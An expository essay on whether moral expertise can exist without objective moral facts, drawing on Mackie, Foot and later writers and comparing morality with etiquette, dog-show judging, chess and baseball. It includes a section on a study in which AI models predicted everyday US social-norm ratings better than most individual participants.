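# Expertise without objective truth: etiquette, games, law and taste as models for moral judgment

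## What an expert needs, and what moral error theory denies

Moral expertise is the ability to judge moral questions better than other people do. Philosophers disagree about whether it exists, and much of the disagreement is about whether there is anything for a moral expert to be right about. According to moral error theory, there isn't, because people who make moral judgments claim to state objective moral facts, no such facts exist, and so the judgments are in error. The philosopher J. L. Mackie gave the view its name and its best-known defence in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977).

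Error theory does not by itself settle whether there can be moral experts, because many fields have experts even though nature supplies no standard. In competitive diving, for example, a judge who gives full marks to a diver who hit the water bent at the hips has made a mistake, and the other judges or a slow-motion replay can show it. Physics explains why a bent entry makes a bigger splash than a straight one, but people decided that a bigger splash should lose marks. Etiquette, law and the criticism of novels look similar, in that people made the standards and some people judge by them much better than others.

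### Two senses of "objective"

A mind-independent fact is one that would hold whatever anyone thought, felt or agreed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* gives the example of a diamond, which is made of carbon even if everyone believes otherwise. Its price is different, because if everyone thought a $1,000 diamond was worth more, it would be worth more. So a rough test for mind-independence is whether everyone could be wrong at once.

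The definition needs care in ethics, since most moral questions concern minds in some way. Whether an act was cruel depends on what the agent intended and how much it hurt. A moral fact can depend on minds in this way and still count as mind-independent, as long as it doesn't depend on what people think about the act's moral standing. If torture is wrong as a mind-independent fact, the victim's pain may well be what makes it wrong, but it would still be wrong if everybody approved of it.

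People also call a judgment objective to mean that it can be corrected by shared methods. Two people who disagree can count, measure, replay the film or look up the rule, and the result does not depend on which of them does it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* makes a similar distinction in science between faithfulness to the facts and the absence of personal bias.

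A judgment can be objective in either sense without being objective in the other. The number of fish in the Thames at noon on the day Chaucer died is as mind-independent as anything could be, and no method will ever correct a guess about it. The rule that a crooked entry costs marks would vanish if divers and officials stopped accepting it, yet anyone can use it to correct a careless judge. (An actual score mixes the two. How many twists the diver completed is a mind-independent fact, and a whole panel could miscount them.)

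Agreement alone does not make a value mind-independent. Mackie put this as "intersubjectivity is not objectivity". If everyone on Earth valued the same thing, they would share a value, but there might still be nothing outside them to support it. When Mackie denied that there are objective values, he meant mind-independent ones, which leaves open how far shared methods can correct a moral judgment.

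### The two steps of the theory

*Not Just Errors* (Moberger 2017) splits Mackie's theory into a semantic claim about what moral judgments mean and an ontological claim about what exists, which need separate arguments. The semantic claim is that someone who calls stealing wrong is claiming, among other things, that there is a requirement not to steal which does not come from the speaker, from society or from any other person, "even God". To illustrate such a requirement, Mackie compared a creditor's demand for payment to an invisible hook that reaches out and fishes for the money. The ontological claim is that the world contains no such requirements. If both claims are true, ordinary moral judgments involve a mistake, although scholars still dispute whether Mackie meant to reject all moral truths or only objective ones.

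Moral error theory is usually compared with atheism. An atheist takes "God loves you" to be an assertion that aims at truth but misses. Other philosophers deny objective moral facts without finding any error. A. J. Ayer held that "Stealing money is wrong" asserts nothing and amounts to saying "Stealing money!!" in a disapproving tone, so nobody who says it is mistaken. Others accept that moral facts exist but hold that people create them, as they create prices. The error theorist therefore depends heavily on the semantic claim that moral judgments assert objective facts, and the evidence for it is not strong. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article points out, it is very unclear how far common sense treats moral facts as mind-independent, and many experiments meant to measure this seem instead to have measured whether people think moral truths are the same for every group. The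 article also mentions that people seem unwilling to defer to experts when they form moral views. That would be strange if they thought of morality as a body of facts like chemistry.

Mackie gave two main arguments for the claim that nothing in the world corresponds to moral judgments. The argument from relativity, or disagreement, starts from the fact that moral codes differ greatly between societies and periods. A first reply is that people also disagree about the history of the universe, yet nobody concludes that it has no history. Mackie answered that scientific disagreement mostly comes from thin evidence, whereas moral disagreement reflects different ways of life. He suggested that people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, rather than the reverse. If that is the better explanation of moral views, objective values play no part in producing them. This is an inference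 to the best explanation, so its strength depends on how weak the rival explanations are. Someone who thinks that self-interest and bad information account for most moral disagreement can resist it.

The argument from queerness carried more weight with Mackie by 1977. Berker (2019), in *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist*, notes that in an article of 1946 he had ranked the two arguments the other way. Berker sets out the standard version, which he thinks misreads Mackie's conclusion, roughly as follows:

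1. It is part of the meaning of "moral obligation" that an obligation is objectively prescriptive: it directs people whatever they happen to want or to have agreed.
2. Nothing in the world is objectively prescriptive.
3. So there are no moral obligations.

Mackie's case rests mainly on his second argument, the argument from queerness. He wrote that objective values would be "utterly different from anything else in the universe". His model was Plato's Form of the Good, an eternal reality. Merely knowing it tells people what to do and makes them do it, despite any contrary inclination. Psychology and social science can explain a desire, a threat or a custom, but they have no place for a fact with a demand built into it, and it is hard to see what sense or instrument could detect one. Mackie thought the objectivist's best reply was to look for companions in guilt, other things people accept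 that are just as strange. Later critics have offered the requirement to believe what the evidence supports as an example. If queerness rules out moral requirements, it seems to rule out that one too, and then it is hard to say in what sense anybody ought to accept Mackie's argument.

R. M. Hare, another Oxford philosopher, doubted that anything would change for the expert if these arguments succeeded. He imagined two worlds, one with objective values built into it and one without, whose inhabitants care about exactly the same things, and he could see no difference between them. Mackie replied that the worlds differ in how people come to care about something new. In a world with objective values they could do it "merely by finding something out", whereas in a world without them a new concern is a change in the person's own feelings.

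The traditional moral expert belongs to the first of Hare's worlds. Plato's philosopher-kings know the Good after years of difficult study, and so can be trusted with unchecked power. There can be no such experts under error theory, on which there are no objective moral truths to know.

Some people may not want an expert on objective moral truth. Brandon, in *The Anthropocentricity of Ethical Norms as an Argument for Subjectivism*, argues that if values were objective, humanity could be as wrong about them as it once was about the motion of the Earth. If an expert discovered that the Carthaginian god Ba'al really is in charge and that those who sacrificed their children to him were right, Brandon suspects that professed objectivists would be horrified and refuse to obey. This would show that they do not treat morality as something to discover. The argument tests intuitions well but is not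 conclusive. An objectivist can reply that a god's commands would not make child sacrifice right, and that confidence on this point is like confidence in arithmetic, which nobody takes as a sign that people invented it.

### Mackie on standards

Evaluations can be true or false even if, as Mackie held, there are no objective values. He explains this early in *Ethics*, in a section called "Standards of Evaluation", with examples that include grading apples, awarding prizes at sheepdog trials, and judging diving championships. In each case the judges share a standard, meaning the rules, aims or criteria by which something counts as better or worse, correct or incorrect. The standard may be written down or simply understood. If it is definite enough, a claim about how well a given apple or dog meets it is true or false. The same goes for "That dive deserved more points under these rules". When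 such a claim is true, it is called a standard-relative truth.

Mackie extended the point to justice. If a court convicts someone it knows to be innocent, its verdict conflicts with what the law and the facts together require, whatever the court feels about it. Ridge (2020), in *Reinventing Ethics*, quotes Mackie's remark that the justice of decisions relative to standards "can be a thoroughly objective matter". So Mackie could call a verdict unjust and mean it as a plain truth, even though he was a subjectivist.

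This does not settle which standard to use, but Mackie did not think the choice arbitrary. The standards for sheepdogs bear some relation to the work people keep sheepdogs to do, and the standards for apples to what people like in apples. Real trial rules support this view. The International Sheep Dog Society's *Rules for Trials* include gathering, driving and penning sheep, shedding (separating some from the flock) and singling (separating one), and the stated reason is that a shepherd may need any of these on the daily round. A trial that scored dogs on the gloss of their coats would be a bad test of their ability to do this work.

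But the purpose does not fix the standard completely. Nothing about sheep farming determines exactly how many points to deduct for a crooked drive compared with a botched pen, so somebody has to decide, and another sensible committee might decide differently. Whether a standard serves a purpose is a question of fact, but the purpose itself comes from what people want, not from nature. Brandon points out that there is factual advice for someone who wants healthy rabbits (give them lettuce) and equally factual advice for someone who wants a virulent strain of smallpox, and the facts do not determine which of these to want.

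On Mackie's account, evaluation can be objective only to this extent. An error theorist can agree that lying is wrong relative to a given moral code, and that the code helps people live together. But the error theorist denies that any moral code has a further basis in the nature of things that would bind people who reject the code and its aims. Someone who rejects the code still breaks it by lying, much as, on the philosopher Philippa Foot's view of etiquette, a rude person breaks a rule of manners whether or not they have any reason to care.

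### Three requirements

If expertise does not require mind-independent facts about value, it must depend on something else. Dog judging is a useful example because its organisations have written down so much of what it requires. Expertise in judging dogs needs a standard that makes verdicts right or wrong, a skill that some people have more of than others, and a way to distinguish skilled judges from pretenders.

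Without a standard, nobody can make a mistake, so nobody can be good at avoiding them. The American Kennel Club's *From the Judges Stand* describes the judge's duty as comparing each dog with a written breed standard, which describes the perfect specimen in detail. For herding events, the club's rulebook describes a perfect run on each course and gives guidance on how many points to deduct for each fault.

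A standard that anyone could apply at a glance would not create experts either. It takes no special training to see which of two runners finished ten metres ahead. Judging a sheepdog is harder. USBCHA, which sanctions many American trials, describes its *Judging Guidelines* (2025) on the first page as "a guide to the judging of trials, not a set of rules", and says that judges must weigh all the relevant circumstances and adjust their deductions. A dog may bring its sheep in crookedly because it is a poor dog or because it drew a wild bunch of sheep. A judge cannot work out which from a table of deductions, so somebody could know the guidelines by heart and still judge badly.

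The check is the easiest requirement to forget, because a confident pretender can sound like a real expert. Aspiring British dog-show judges must pass an assessment called "Eye for a Dog". According to The Kennel Club (2022), candidates must show that they understand how dogs are built and move, can examine a dog efficiently and can recognise different breeds, but they need no prior knowledge of any breed standard. This usefully separates a trained eye from knowledge of the rules, since a person can have either one alone. But established judges presumably do the marking, which limits the test to picking out people who see dogs as they do.

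That limit does little harm in a dog show, but it matters a great deal when experts claim to know about something beyond their own standard, as astrology shows. Astrologers have a standard, set out in textbooks that explain how to draw up a chart for the time and place of a birth and what each position of the planets means. Their skill takes years to learn, an experienced astrologer can catch a beginner's errors, and they even hold examinations. By the astrologers' standard, it is true that someone born on 5 October has the Sun in Libra.

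But astrologers also claim that the chart reveals a person's character, and no textbook can make that true. In 1985 the physicist Shawn Carlson published a test of this claim in the journal *Nature*. Astrologers received a person's birth chart and had to pick that person's personality profile out of three. They had expected to succeed at least half the time. They succeeded about a third of the time, as they would have by guessing, so their expertise about charts did not extend to people's characters.

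A diving judge does not have this problem, because diving scores are only judgments under the rules of diving. If Mackie is right about what ordinary moral judgments mean, people who make them are in the astrologer's position. Someone might apply a moral code with great subtlety, and win the respect of everyone else trained in it, even though the code was not objectively binding as it claimed to be. The comparison with astrology is inexact in two ways. No comparable experiment could show that the moral claim is false, so the case against it has to rest on arguments like the one from queerness. And people who give up astrology lose nothing they need, whereas people who give up objective values still have to live with one another. Mackie remarked that "perhaps the truest teachers of moral philosophy" are the outlaws and thieves in Locke, who keep faith among themselves because the gang would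 otherwise fall apart. Some members of such a gang will be better than others at saying what its rules require when two thieves fall out over a share, and none of them needs to believe that the rules are objectively binding.

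## Etiquette and the "should" that does not depend on caring

A thief who cheats the rest of his gang usually has reason to regret it, because he needs them. Rules of etiquette also apply to people who need nothing from those they offend. If a man talks loudly through the speeches at a wedding, the other guests will think him rude, even if they learn that he has never cared about manners. Many philosophers had noticed that people can't escape a moral requirement by not caring about it, and had taken this as a sign of morality's special authority. Philippa Foot (1920–2010), who taught philosophy at Oxford and later in Los Angeles, replied that people can't escape the rules of etiquette that way either.

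### Two things Kant's phrase can mean

Immanuel Kant distinguished hypothetical imperatives from categorical ones. A hypothetical imperative applies only to people with a certain aim. For example, someone who wants to bisect a line should use a ruler and compasses. A categorical imperative applies to people whatever they want, and Kant thought all moral requirements were categorical. Foot, in *In Defence of the Hypothetical Imperative* (1971), argued that the phrase "hypothetical imperative" conflates a question about the word "should" with a question about how people reason.

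Foot distinguished two uses of "should" by whether the speaker has to withdraw it when the other person turns out not to care. Suppose a woman tells her brother that he should telephone the manager again, because he wants a particular job. If he no longer wants the job, she must withdraw her advice or find some other support for it. Foot called this use hypothetical and thought it the most common. The moral "should" is non-hypothetical. If someone should not do a thing because it would rob innocent people of their lives or liberty, the speaker need not withdraw the "should" when that person turns out not to mind, because the nature of the act is support enough.

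Foot found the same "should" in club rules and etiquette, where nobody expects much authority. A club secretary tells a member that he should not bring ladies into the smoking room. The member is resigning the next day and would welcome a reputation as an iconoclast. The secretary still need not withdraw the statement, because the rule applies to this member like any other. Similarly, an invitation in the third person ("Mrs Smith requests the pleasure of your company") should get a reply in the third person, and this rule applies even to people who quite sensibly ignore it. Foot used the invitation example again in "Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives" (1972), where she called the rule "this piece of nonsense". Hauptli (2013) quotes the passage at length in *Foot's "Morality As A System of Hypothetical Imperatives"*.

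The question is what it takes to reason from "I should" to "so I'll do it". Suppose a man asks why he shouldn't steal when he could get away with it. Someone explains that people are much worse off when they must constantly guard their possessions. If the man cares how other people fare, he now has a reason not to steal. If he doesn't care, and acts only on what serves his desires or interests, he will say that he has no reason, and the bare fact that he morally shouldn't steal won't matter to him. Most people already reason like this about etiquette. They agree that, according to etiquette, they should answer a third-person invitation in the third person, but they don't regard that as any reason to do it.

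So a "should" can apply to people regardless of what they want and still leave them without a reason to comply. Someone may object that morality is different, because every moral "should" does come with a reason. Foot answered with a dilemma. If a non-hypothetical "should" always gives people a reason, then anybody can create reasons by making up silly rules and phrasing them in the right way. A club could give its members a reason to hop through the door on Tuesdays just by resolving that they should, which is absurd. But if a non-hypothetical "should" can come without a reason, then its use in moral talk does not show that everyone has a reason to be moral. Foot complained that her opponents tend to say that moral considerations "just do" give reasons, when a devotee of etiquette could say the same about the rules of etiquette.

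The dilemma leaves open that people have reasons to be moral on some ground other than the form of moral language. Kant offered such a ground when he tried to show that immoral action is irrational, and Foot claimed only that people who reject this attempt have no other argument from Kant against her. The Kant scholar Lewis White Beck (1971) replied to her paper in *Mrs. Foot on the Sufficiency of Hypothetical Imperatives*. People ought to avoid logical fallacies whether or not they want a good reputation as logicians, and Beck thought morality was more like this than like table manners. If he is right about logic, some non-hypothetical "shoulds" do give everyone reasons. Foot can accept that, since she needed only that some of them don't.

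Foot did not think that morality would suffer if it gave reasons only to people who cared about its ends. Kant feared that it would, but she thought this was because he believed that people who act on their desires always seek their own pleasure or advantage. A person may want above all to help others, and can then have the virtue of charity without any thought of duty. Foot compared such people to volunteers in an army, and remarked that the people of Leningrad, during the siege, do not seem to have worried that their devotion to the city was only a contingent fact about them. She even thought that people could give up the non-hypothetical moral "should". Members of a group with a common aim (she mentions preventing war and robbing a bank) tell one another what they should do without adding "because we want to", and they don't say that an outsider who lacks the aim should go along with it.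 If moral talk worked like that, Foot thought, people would lose little more than a way of expressing hostility to those who don't share their moral concerns.

### Why this is not error theory

Foot thought that many ordinary moral judgments were true. She is easily mistaken for an error theorist because she denied that morality has the special authority people feel it has. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018), she defended the objectivity of morality throughout her career, and her comparison with etiquette often misleads people into thinking that she regarded moral rules as mere conventions. She held that facts about human good and harm determine what counts as moral. In a 1959 paper, she imagined a man who thinks it a duty to clasp his hands three times in an hour. She argued that his view is not a moral one unless he can connect the clasping with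 some human good or harm.

Foot's opposition to subjectivism went back to 1945. She told the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve in an interview that she had returned to Oxford as the news of the concentration camps came out. The theories then current there held that moral judgments expressed attitudes, so someone who condemned the Nazis could say only that their attitude was different, not that they were mistaken. She was sure that this was wrong, and her later comparison of morality with etiquette is consistent with that conviction. On her 1972 view, it is true that a Nazi acted wickedly, though he may have had no reason to act otherwise. A man who rejects morality because he sees no reason to obey it, she wrote, "can be convicted of villainy but not of inconsistency".

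Foot did reject the further thought that people simply *have to* do what is right. She suspected that it was only a feeling, like feeling that one is falling without believing that one is moving downwards. Mackie also thought that nothing in the world corresponds to this "have to", but he took it to be part of what people mean when they call an act wrong. Foot came closest to him when she remarked that there was "an element of deception in the official line about morality", which *Volunteers and Conscripts* (2020), a paper on her early view, discusses. For her, the deception lay in what people say *about* morality to bolster it, and "stealing is wrong" could be true without those claims.

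*The Grammar of Goodness* (Voorhoeve, 2009) traces the stages by which Foot came to answer her own challenge. At first she argued that everyone has a reason to acquire virtues because virtues benefit whoever has them. She then compared morality with etiquette. In *Natural Goodness* (2001) she argued that acting on moral reasons is part of being rational, starting from how people judge plants and animals. A peacock needs its bright tail to get a mate, so a peacock without one is defective. A blue tit without its patch of blue is only unusual, because as far as she knew the patch plays no such part in the bird's life. Human beings have needs of this kind too. In *The Natural*, an interview with Philosophy Experiments, Foot gives the example that children are born helpless, so somebody has to look after them, whether people love children or hate them.

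Foot also gave up the idea that reasons must rest on desires. A smoker who quits for her health does not need to desire a healthy old age, according to an Oxford University Press summary of one of Foot's later papers. The smoker recognises a reason everyone has, which is to take care of their own future. On this view, a man who sees no reason not to steal is reasoning badly, and if he asks why he should do what is rational, there is nothing more to tell him.

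An error theorist can agree with much of this. People do need to trust one another and raise children, and there may well be a standard by which those who never help with either are defective members of the species. But Foot's question of 1971 comes up again, because a man can accept that he falls short of the standard for his species and still ask what reason that gives *him* to change. Foot's answer was that a rational person sees the reason, which is the sort of claim Mackie found queer. Her earlier papers are therefore more useful to an error theorist than the book that replaced them, because they explain how a rule can apply to everyone, and how someone can be right or wrong about what it requires, without the rule being binding in Mackie's sense.

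### Formal and authoritative standards

Philosophers now usually make Foot's point by distinguishing formal standards from authoritative ones. People can meet or break a formal standard, but it does not by itself give everyone a reason to comply. An authoritative standard is supposed to give everyone it covers a real reason to comply. McPherson and Plunkett (2024), who prefer the word "generic" to "formal", give an example in *Authoritative Normativity* of a seven-year-old's treehouse club with a rule that everyone must wear a hat inside. A parent who leans in bareheaded to say that dinner is ready has broken the rule. The rule has no exception for people who don't care about it, so it is as categorical in form as "Do not steal", but the parent has no reason to worry about breaking it. Chess rules and recipes are formal standards too.

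It is hard to say what that reality amounts to. Phrases such as "what you really and truly ought to do" only repeat the idea with more emphasis. The philosopher Derek Baker doubts that the idea makes sense at all. If the moral "ought" conflicts with the "ought" of etiquette, appealing to a further, authoritative "ought" to settle the matter adds a third to the two already in conflict, and people can still ask why they ought to heed that one. Foot similarly said that she had never met anyone who could explain an "ought" that belonged to no particular system, such as morality, prudence or manners.

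The best evidence that people have the idea of an authoritative standard comes from cases where standards conflict. McPherson and Plunkett describe a person who decides that morality requires her to stay and help, and that self-interest favours taking the money and running. She then asks herself what she ought to do. Since she already knows what each recommends, she seems to be asking for an answer with more authority than either. Her question may make sense but have no answer, just as "the largest prime number" makes sense although there is no such number. An error theorist who accepts the distinction will hold roughly that people understand what an authoritative standard would be, but that there aren't any.

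### A rude guest

Etiquette is the usual example of a merely formal standard, but people take it more seriously than the rules of a treehouse. Suppose a dinner guest at a friend's house starts eating before she has sat down, looks at his phone through the main course and leaves without thanking her. The next day another guest tells him that he was rude, and he answers that he has no interest in manners. On Foot's account, the other guest need not withdraw the criticism. It is less clear whether the rude guest had any reason to behave better.

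Woods (2018), in *The Authority of Formality*, thinks he probably did. Woods invents a code called "schmetiquette", which covers the same ground as etiquette but gives slightly different verdicts. We can break its rules, but "what's schmetiquette to us?" is a complete answer to anyone who complains. The rude guest has no such answer, because he broke the rules of his own society. Woods says that rules like these are in force, meaning that a social group treats people who break them as open to criticism and takes being open to criticism seriously. He adapts the idea from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Etiquette and schmetiquette are both formal standards in the sense above, but only etiquette is in force.

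Someone can be open to criticism without deserving it. A person who wanders harmlessly over a do-not-cross line is liable to prosecution but does not deserve it. Similarly, if the guest had walked out because his friend kept mocking another guest's stammer, he would have been rude but justified. His friend could truthfully say that walking out of a dinner is bad manners, but it would be foolish of her to say so.

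Woods argues that people in the group would rather not be open to criticism for their manners, so they have, as a group, a reason to keep to their code simply because it is theirs. A member who shares their concern has this reason too, and since the code includes thanking the host, he has a reason to thank her. The strength of that reason depends on how much reason he has to respect the code, which may not be much. On Woods's account, etiquette therefore has real authority, but other considerations can easily outweigh it, and it would disappear if people stopped taking the code seriously.

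The weak step is from the group to the member. The guest says he doesn't mind what anyone thinks of his manners. If reasons come from desires, he may have no reason of this kind, and Woods allows that people who disagree with their community may not have one. If reasons come from what is valuable, then belonging to the group might give him a reason to keep its customs whatever he feels about them. But an error theorist will want to know where that value comes from.

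In *Mere formalities*, Wodak (2018) explains etiquette as a kind of fiction. People say "I must put the fork here, but I don't really have to", much as they say that Sherlock Holmes is a detective but not really a detective. Wodak imagines children in a wood who pretend that the tree stumps are bears. They run away from the stumps, sneak up on them with ropes and tell one another that they must capture them. The fiction guides what they do, although they don't believe it. On his view, adults who regard etiquette as a mere formality have the same attitude to "I must put the fork here". Reasons of etiquette then exist only inside the fiction, so any real reason outweighs them, just as a small real turkey outweighs a drawing of a one-ton turkey.

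Wodak still accepts that people often have a real moral reason to follow local manners, because doing so is often a way of showing respect. The guest's friend had cooked for him, and he treated her like a waitress. On Wodak's account, he did have a reason to thank her, because of what the thanks would have meant to her.

Suppose the guest hurt nobody and only used the wrong fork. If the rule about forks is in force, then on Woods's view the guest had a small but real reason to use the right one, and on Wodak's view he had none. Most people would probably side with Wodak. But Woods can answer that if nobody at the table would criticise a wrong fork, the rule is no longer in force in that company, so on his view the guest had no reason either. The two views disagree only where people do criticise a harmless breach, and in those cases the reason Woods recognises will usually be slight.

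Cruel codes are a harder test for Woods. Wodak objects that if every established code gives people some reason, however weak, to follow it, then so did the racist etiquette of the American South. He also cites a pimp, interviewed for a radio programme, who beat a woman he was fond of because "the rules of the game" called for it, though he knew it was immoral. Woods accepts that Rosa Parks, who refused to give up her seat on a segregated bus in 1955, was open to criticism under the norms then in force. But he adds that she had overwhelming reason to break them, and that anyone who criticised her would have acted very wrongly. This is uncomfortable, though less so than it sounds, because being open to criticism in his sense means only that a norm in force covers the act. Woods can also say that Parks had no reason at all to respect a code that existed to degrade her, because on his account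 a group's norms give a member reasons only if she stands in the right relation to them, and Parks plainly did not.

One problem for Wodak is that laying a table doesn't feel like make-believe, whereas people who read Harry Potter know it is fiction. Wodak replies that etiquette is more like a historical novel, which mixes invention with things the reader also believes. He adds that people notice a fiction most when they leave it, as when the lights come up after a play, and hardly anyone leaves the reach of etiquette. These are fair replies, but McPherson and Plunkett have a different worry. Suppose someone watching a chess match online says that one player ought to sacrifice her bishop while, unknown to the players, the hall has caught fire. The player really ought to leave the building, but the remark is still literally true, given the rules and aims of chess, and the viewer isn't pretending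 anything.

The same goes for "he should have thanked her", said by one dinner guest to another. Like a claim about what a dive deserved, it is true given a standard that both speakers have in mind, and the idea of a fiction adds nothing to it. Wodak's theory is more helpful about people who agree that etiquette calls for something and then ask whether they really have to do it. An error theorist can accept Wodak's theory, since it requires only that people have the concept of a real reason and leaves open whether any standard supplies one. Neither view undermines the idea of an expert on manners. Even if Wodak is right, someone can know a great deal about etiquette, just as they can about Sherlock Holmes.

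### What the expert knows

An expert on etiquette knows what people in a given place expect of one another in a given situation. Those expectations exist only because people share them. Gilbert (1971) pointed out in *Foot-Notes*, another reply to Foot, that it would be silly to follow the rule about third-person replies if it had no connection with anybody's wants. Beck observed that people can escape their local code by moving to a place where the same act is harmless, or even compulsory. Woods's example is tipping. In a British pub nobody has to tip, and a customer who wants to should offer the bartender a drink, not leave money on the bar. People who get this wrong may be sniggered at. In the United States customers ought to tip, and those who don't can expect a harsher reaction.

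It follows that a whole society can't be wrong about its manners in the way it could be wrong about what diamonds are made of. But people can be wrong about one another. Every man at a hot formal dinner may be happy for the others to take off their jackets, but believe that they would be shocked if he took off his. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. Anyone who noticed it would understand the manners of that room better than the others did, and might help them by taking off his jacket first.

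Very little of this knowledge is written down, and what is written down goes out of date. Woods remarks that even etiquette needs advice columnists, because people often know its rules only loosely. One of the best known is Judith Martin, who writes as Miss Manners. A columnist can be wrong, for example by insisting on a rule that everyone gave up twenty years ago. But an influential columnist can also make a mistaken rule correct, if enough readers come to expect others to follow it.

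The expert also knows when to bend a rule. In an old story, told of several monarchs and perhaps true of none, a guest at a state banquet drinks from the finger bowl, and the monarch does the same so that the guest won't be embarrassed. Someone who had only memorised the rules would know that the bowl is for washing fingers, but the monarch also understood that the purpose of table manners that evening was to make a guest comfortable.

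Some exceptions to the rules of etiquette are part of the code itself. Nobody thinks it rude to interrupt a toast to warn of a fire, and a person who hesitated would have misunderstood the rule about interrupting. But walking out on a host who mocks someone's stammer is still bad manners, and the guest who does it has decided that something else matters more. A good judge of manners can tell him how rude it will look and whether there is a politer way to make the point. Whether the point is worth the rudeness is a moral question, and someone who knew everything about etiquette could still get it wrong.

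Etiquette has no governing body that examines people the way The Kennel Club examines dog-show judges, so it is not obvious how to tell an expert from a snob. One possible check is to have people judge many situations and see whose judgments come closest to everyone else's.

### How AI models compare

*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) used this check to compare AI models with ordinary people. The researchers paired 37 everyday behaviours, such as arguing, belching, flirting, reading and taking a selfie, with 15 situations, such as on a bus, in church, at a job interview and in one's own room. This gave 555 scenarios. The human ratings came from a January 2023 survey of 555 people (the matching number is a coincidence), all from the United States and roughly balanced by gender, age, education and politics.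 Each participant rated 50 scenarios on a scale from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). In May 2025 the researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to estimate the average rating that people from the United States would give each scenario, repeating the question five times per scenario.

They scored both the model and the participants by mean absolute error, which is the average distance between someone's answers and the group's average for each scenario. For reading in church, the participants' average rating was 6.43, so a participant who answered 7 was off by 0.57 and one who answered 4 was off by 2.43. GPT-4.5 estimated 2.73, so it was off by 3.70, which was one of its worst results.

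GPT-4.5's mean absolute error over all 555 scenarios was 0.68, lower than any participant's. Since the participants could answer only in whole numbers and the model could use decimals, the researchers also rounded its estimates to whole numbers. The rounded estimates were still more accurate than those of 553 of the 555 participants. In August 2025 the researchers repeated the test with three newer models.

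| Model | Participants beaten | Participants beaten after rounding | Mean absolute error | Error after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 100% | 99.6% | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.5% | 98.7% | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 97.8% | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98.0% | 96.0% | 0.87 | 0.95 |

GPT-5 did worse than the older GPT-4.5 on this measure. It was slightly less accurate at estimating the exact human averages, but slightly better at telling which behaviours people find more acceptable than others. Claude Sonnet 4 often gave the same few numbers, such as 4.25 and 7.85.

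These are impressive results for systems with no direct experience of social life, and they show that text contains a great deal of information about manners. But the comparison favoured the models, because the researchers asked them to predict the average rating, whereas they asked participants how appropriate they themselves found each behaviour. Suppose half the country rates chewing gum in class a 2 and the other half rates it an 8. The average is 5, so every participant is off by 3, however well they know what people around them expect. A model that answers 5 gets a perfect score, even though nobody holds that attitude.

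Strimling and colleagues reply that a rating of appropriateness is mostly a report of what a person takes the shared norm to be, so the participants were in effect estimating the same thing. This is partly right, since the question was not how much they liked gum. But nobody asked the participants to guess the average rating. If someone had, those who knew their own standards were unusually strict or lax could have corrected for it. The researchers suggest giving people and models the same task. Until someone does, it is hard to tell how much of the models' lead comes from knowing more about manners and how much from the way the questions were asked. The participants were also ordinary members of the public, and the study did not compare the models with advice columnists or anyone else who might count as an expert.

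GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all rated reading in church as less acceptable than the participants did. Strimling and colleagues suggest that GPT-4.5 did so because it treated reading as a private and slightly disruptive activity, while the participants probably thought of hymns and scripture. The participants gave mumbling at the cinema an average of 4.00, perhaps because it is the politest way to say something to a friend during a film, but none of the four models rated it above 2. All four also rated kissing at the cinema as more acceptable than the participants did, possibly because films and novels often show couples doing it and seldom mention that it might bother the people behind them.

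Some of these errors may have more to do with how the scenarios were worded than with manners. "Read in church" could mean reading the lesson or reading a thriller, and a good columnist would ask which before answering. The test did not let the models ask. It also could not show whether they can bend a rule, because a scenario of a few words leaves out who is present and what they would mind.

When one model rated a behaviour too high or too low, the others tended to err in the same direction. The correlation between any two models' errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Consulting a second model may therefore not reveal the first one's mistakes, because both may have picked up the same false impression from similar text. Human advisers with different upbringings are likely to make different mistakes, so their disagreement is a useful warning.

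Finally, the survey covered only the United States, and the researchers told the models so. Strimling and colleagues point out that everyday norms vary between countries, and that the models might predict the norms of culturally distant societies less well.

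## Games: players, umpires and the automated strike zone

A whole society can't be wrong about its own manners. People invented games too, but everyone who plays a game can be wrong about what follows from its rules. For over a century, chess books taught that a player left with a king and a knight could usually draw against a king and two bishops. In 1983 the computer scientist Ken Thompson used a computer to work through every position of this kind and found that the two bishops nearly always win, although it can take as many as 66 moves.

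### Rules that create an activity

The American philosopher John Searle used table manners and chess to distinguish rules that regulate an activity from rules that create one. García-Carpintero quotes the passage at length in *How to Understand Rule-Constituted Kinds*. The rules of polite table behaviour regulate eating, which people would do without them. Without the rules of chess, two people could push pieces of wood around a board, but they couldn't play chess. Searle called rules like those of chess constitutive rules.

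John Rawls's *Two Concepts of Rules* (1955) uses the word "practice" for any activity whose rules define its roles, moves, penalties and so on, such as games, rituals, trials and parliaments. People could throw a ball and hit it with a stick before anyone invented baseball, but nobody could strike out or steal a base (MIT OpenCourseWare course document).

Rawls distinguished justifying a practice from justifying an action within it. If a boy asks his father why J went to jail yesterday, the father answers that J robbed a bank and a court found him guilty. If the boy asks why people put one another in jail at all, the father has to talk about keeping the public safe. A judge deals with cases like J's, and a legislator decides whether to have prisons. Rawls also used the example of a baseball batter, who is out after three strikes. If he asked for a fourth because it would be best on the whole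 this time, people would take it as a joke. The league could change the rule to four strikes, and there might be good arguments for doing so, but those arguments don't entitle a batter to a fourth strike under the current rule.

Thompson's discovery raised a question about the rules of chess, because a player can claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, and some of the wins with two bishops take longer than that. The International Chess Federation allowed 75 moves in this ending and some others for a few years, then went back to fifty. A computer could work out how long the win takes, but the federation had to decide whether a longer limit made chess a better game.

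Once the rules of a game are in place, they create facts as objective as any others. A king is in checkmate if an enemy piece attacks it and no legal move would leave it unattacked. This is true whatever the players hope, and even if neither has noticed. The philosopher Bernard Suits imagined a spoilsport who hears that his king can't move, picks it up and waves it about. Although he has moved a piece of wood, he hasn't made a move in chess.

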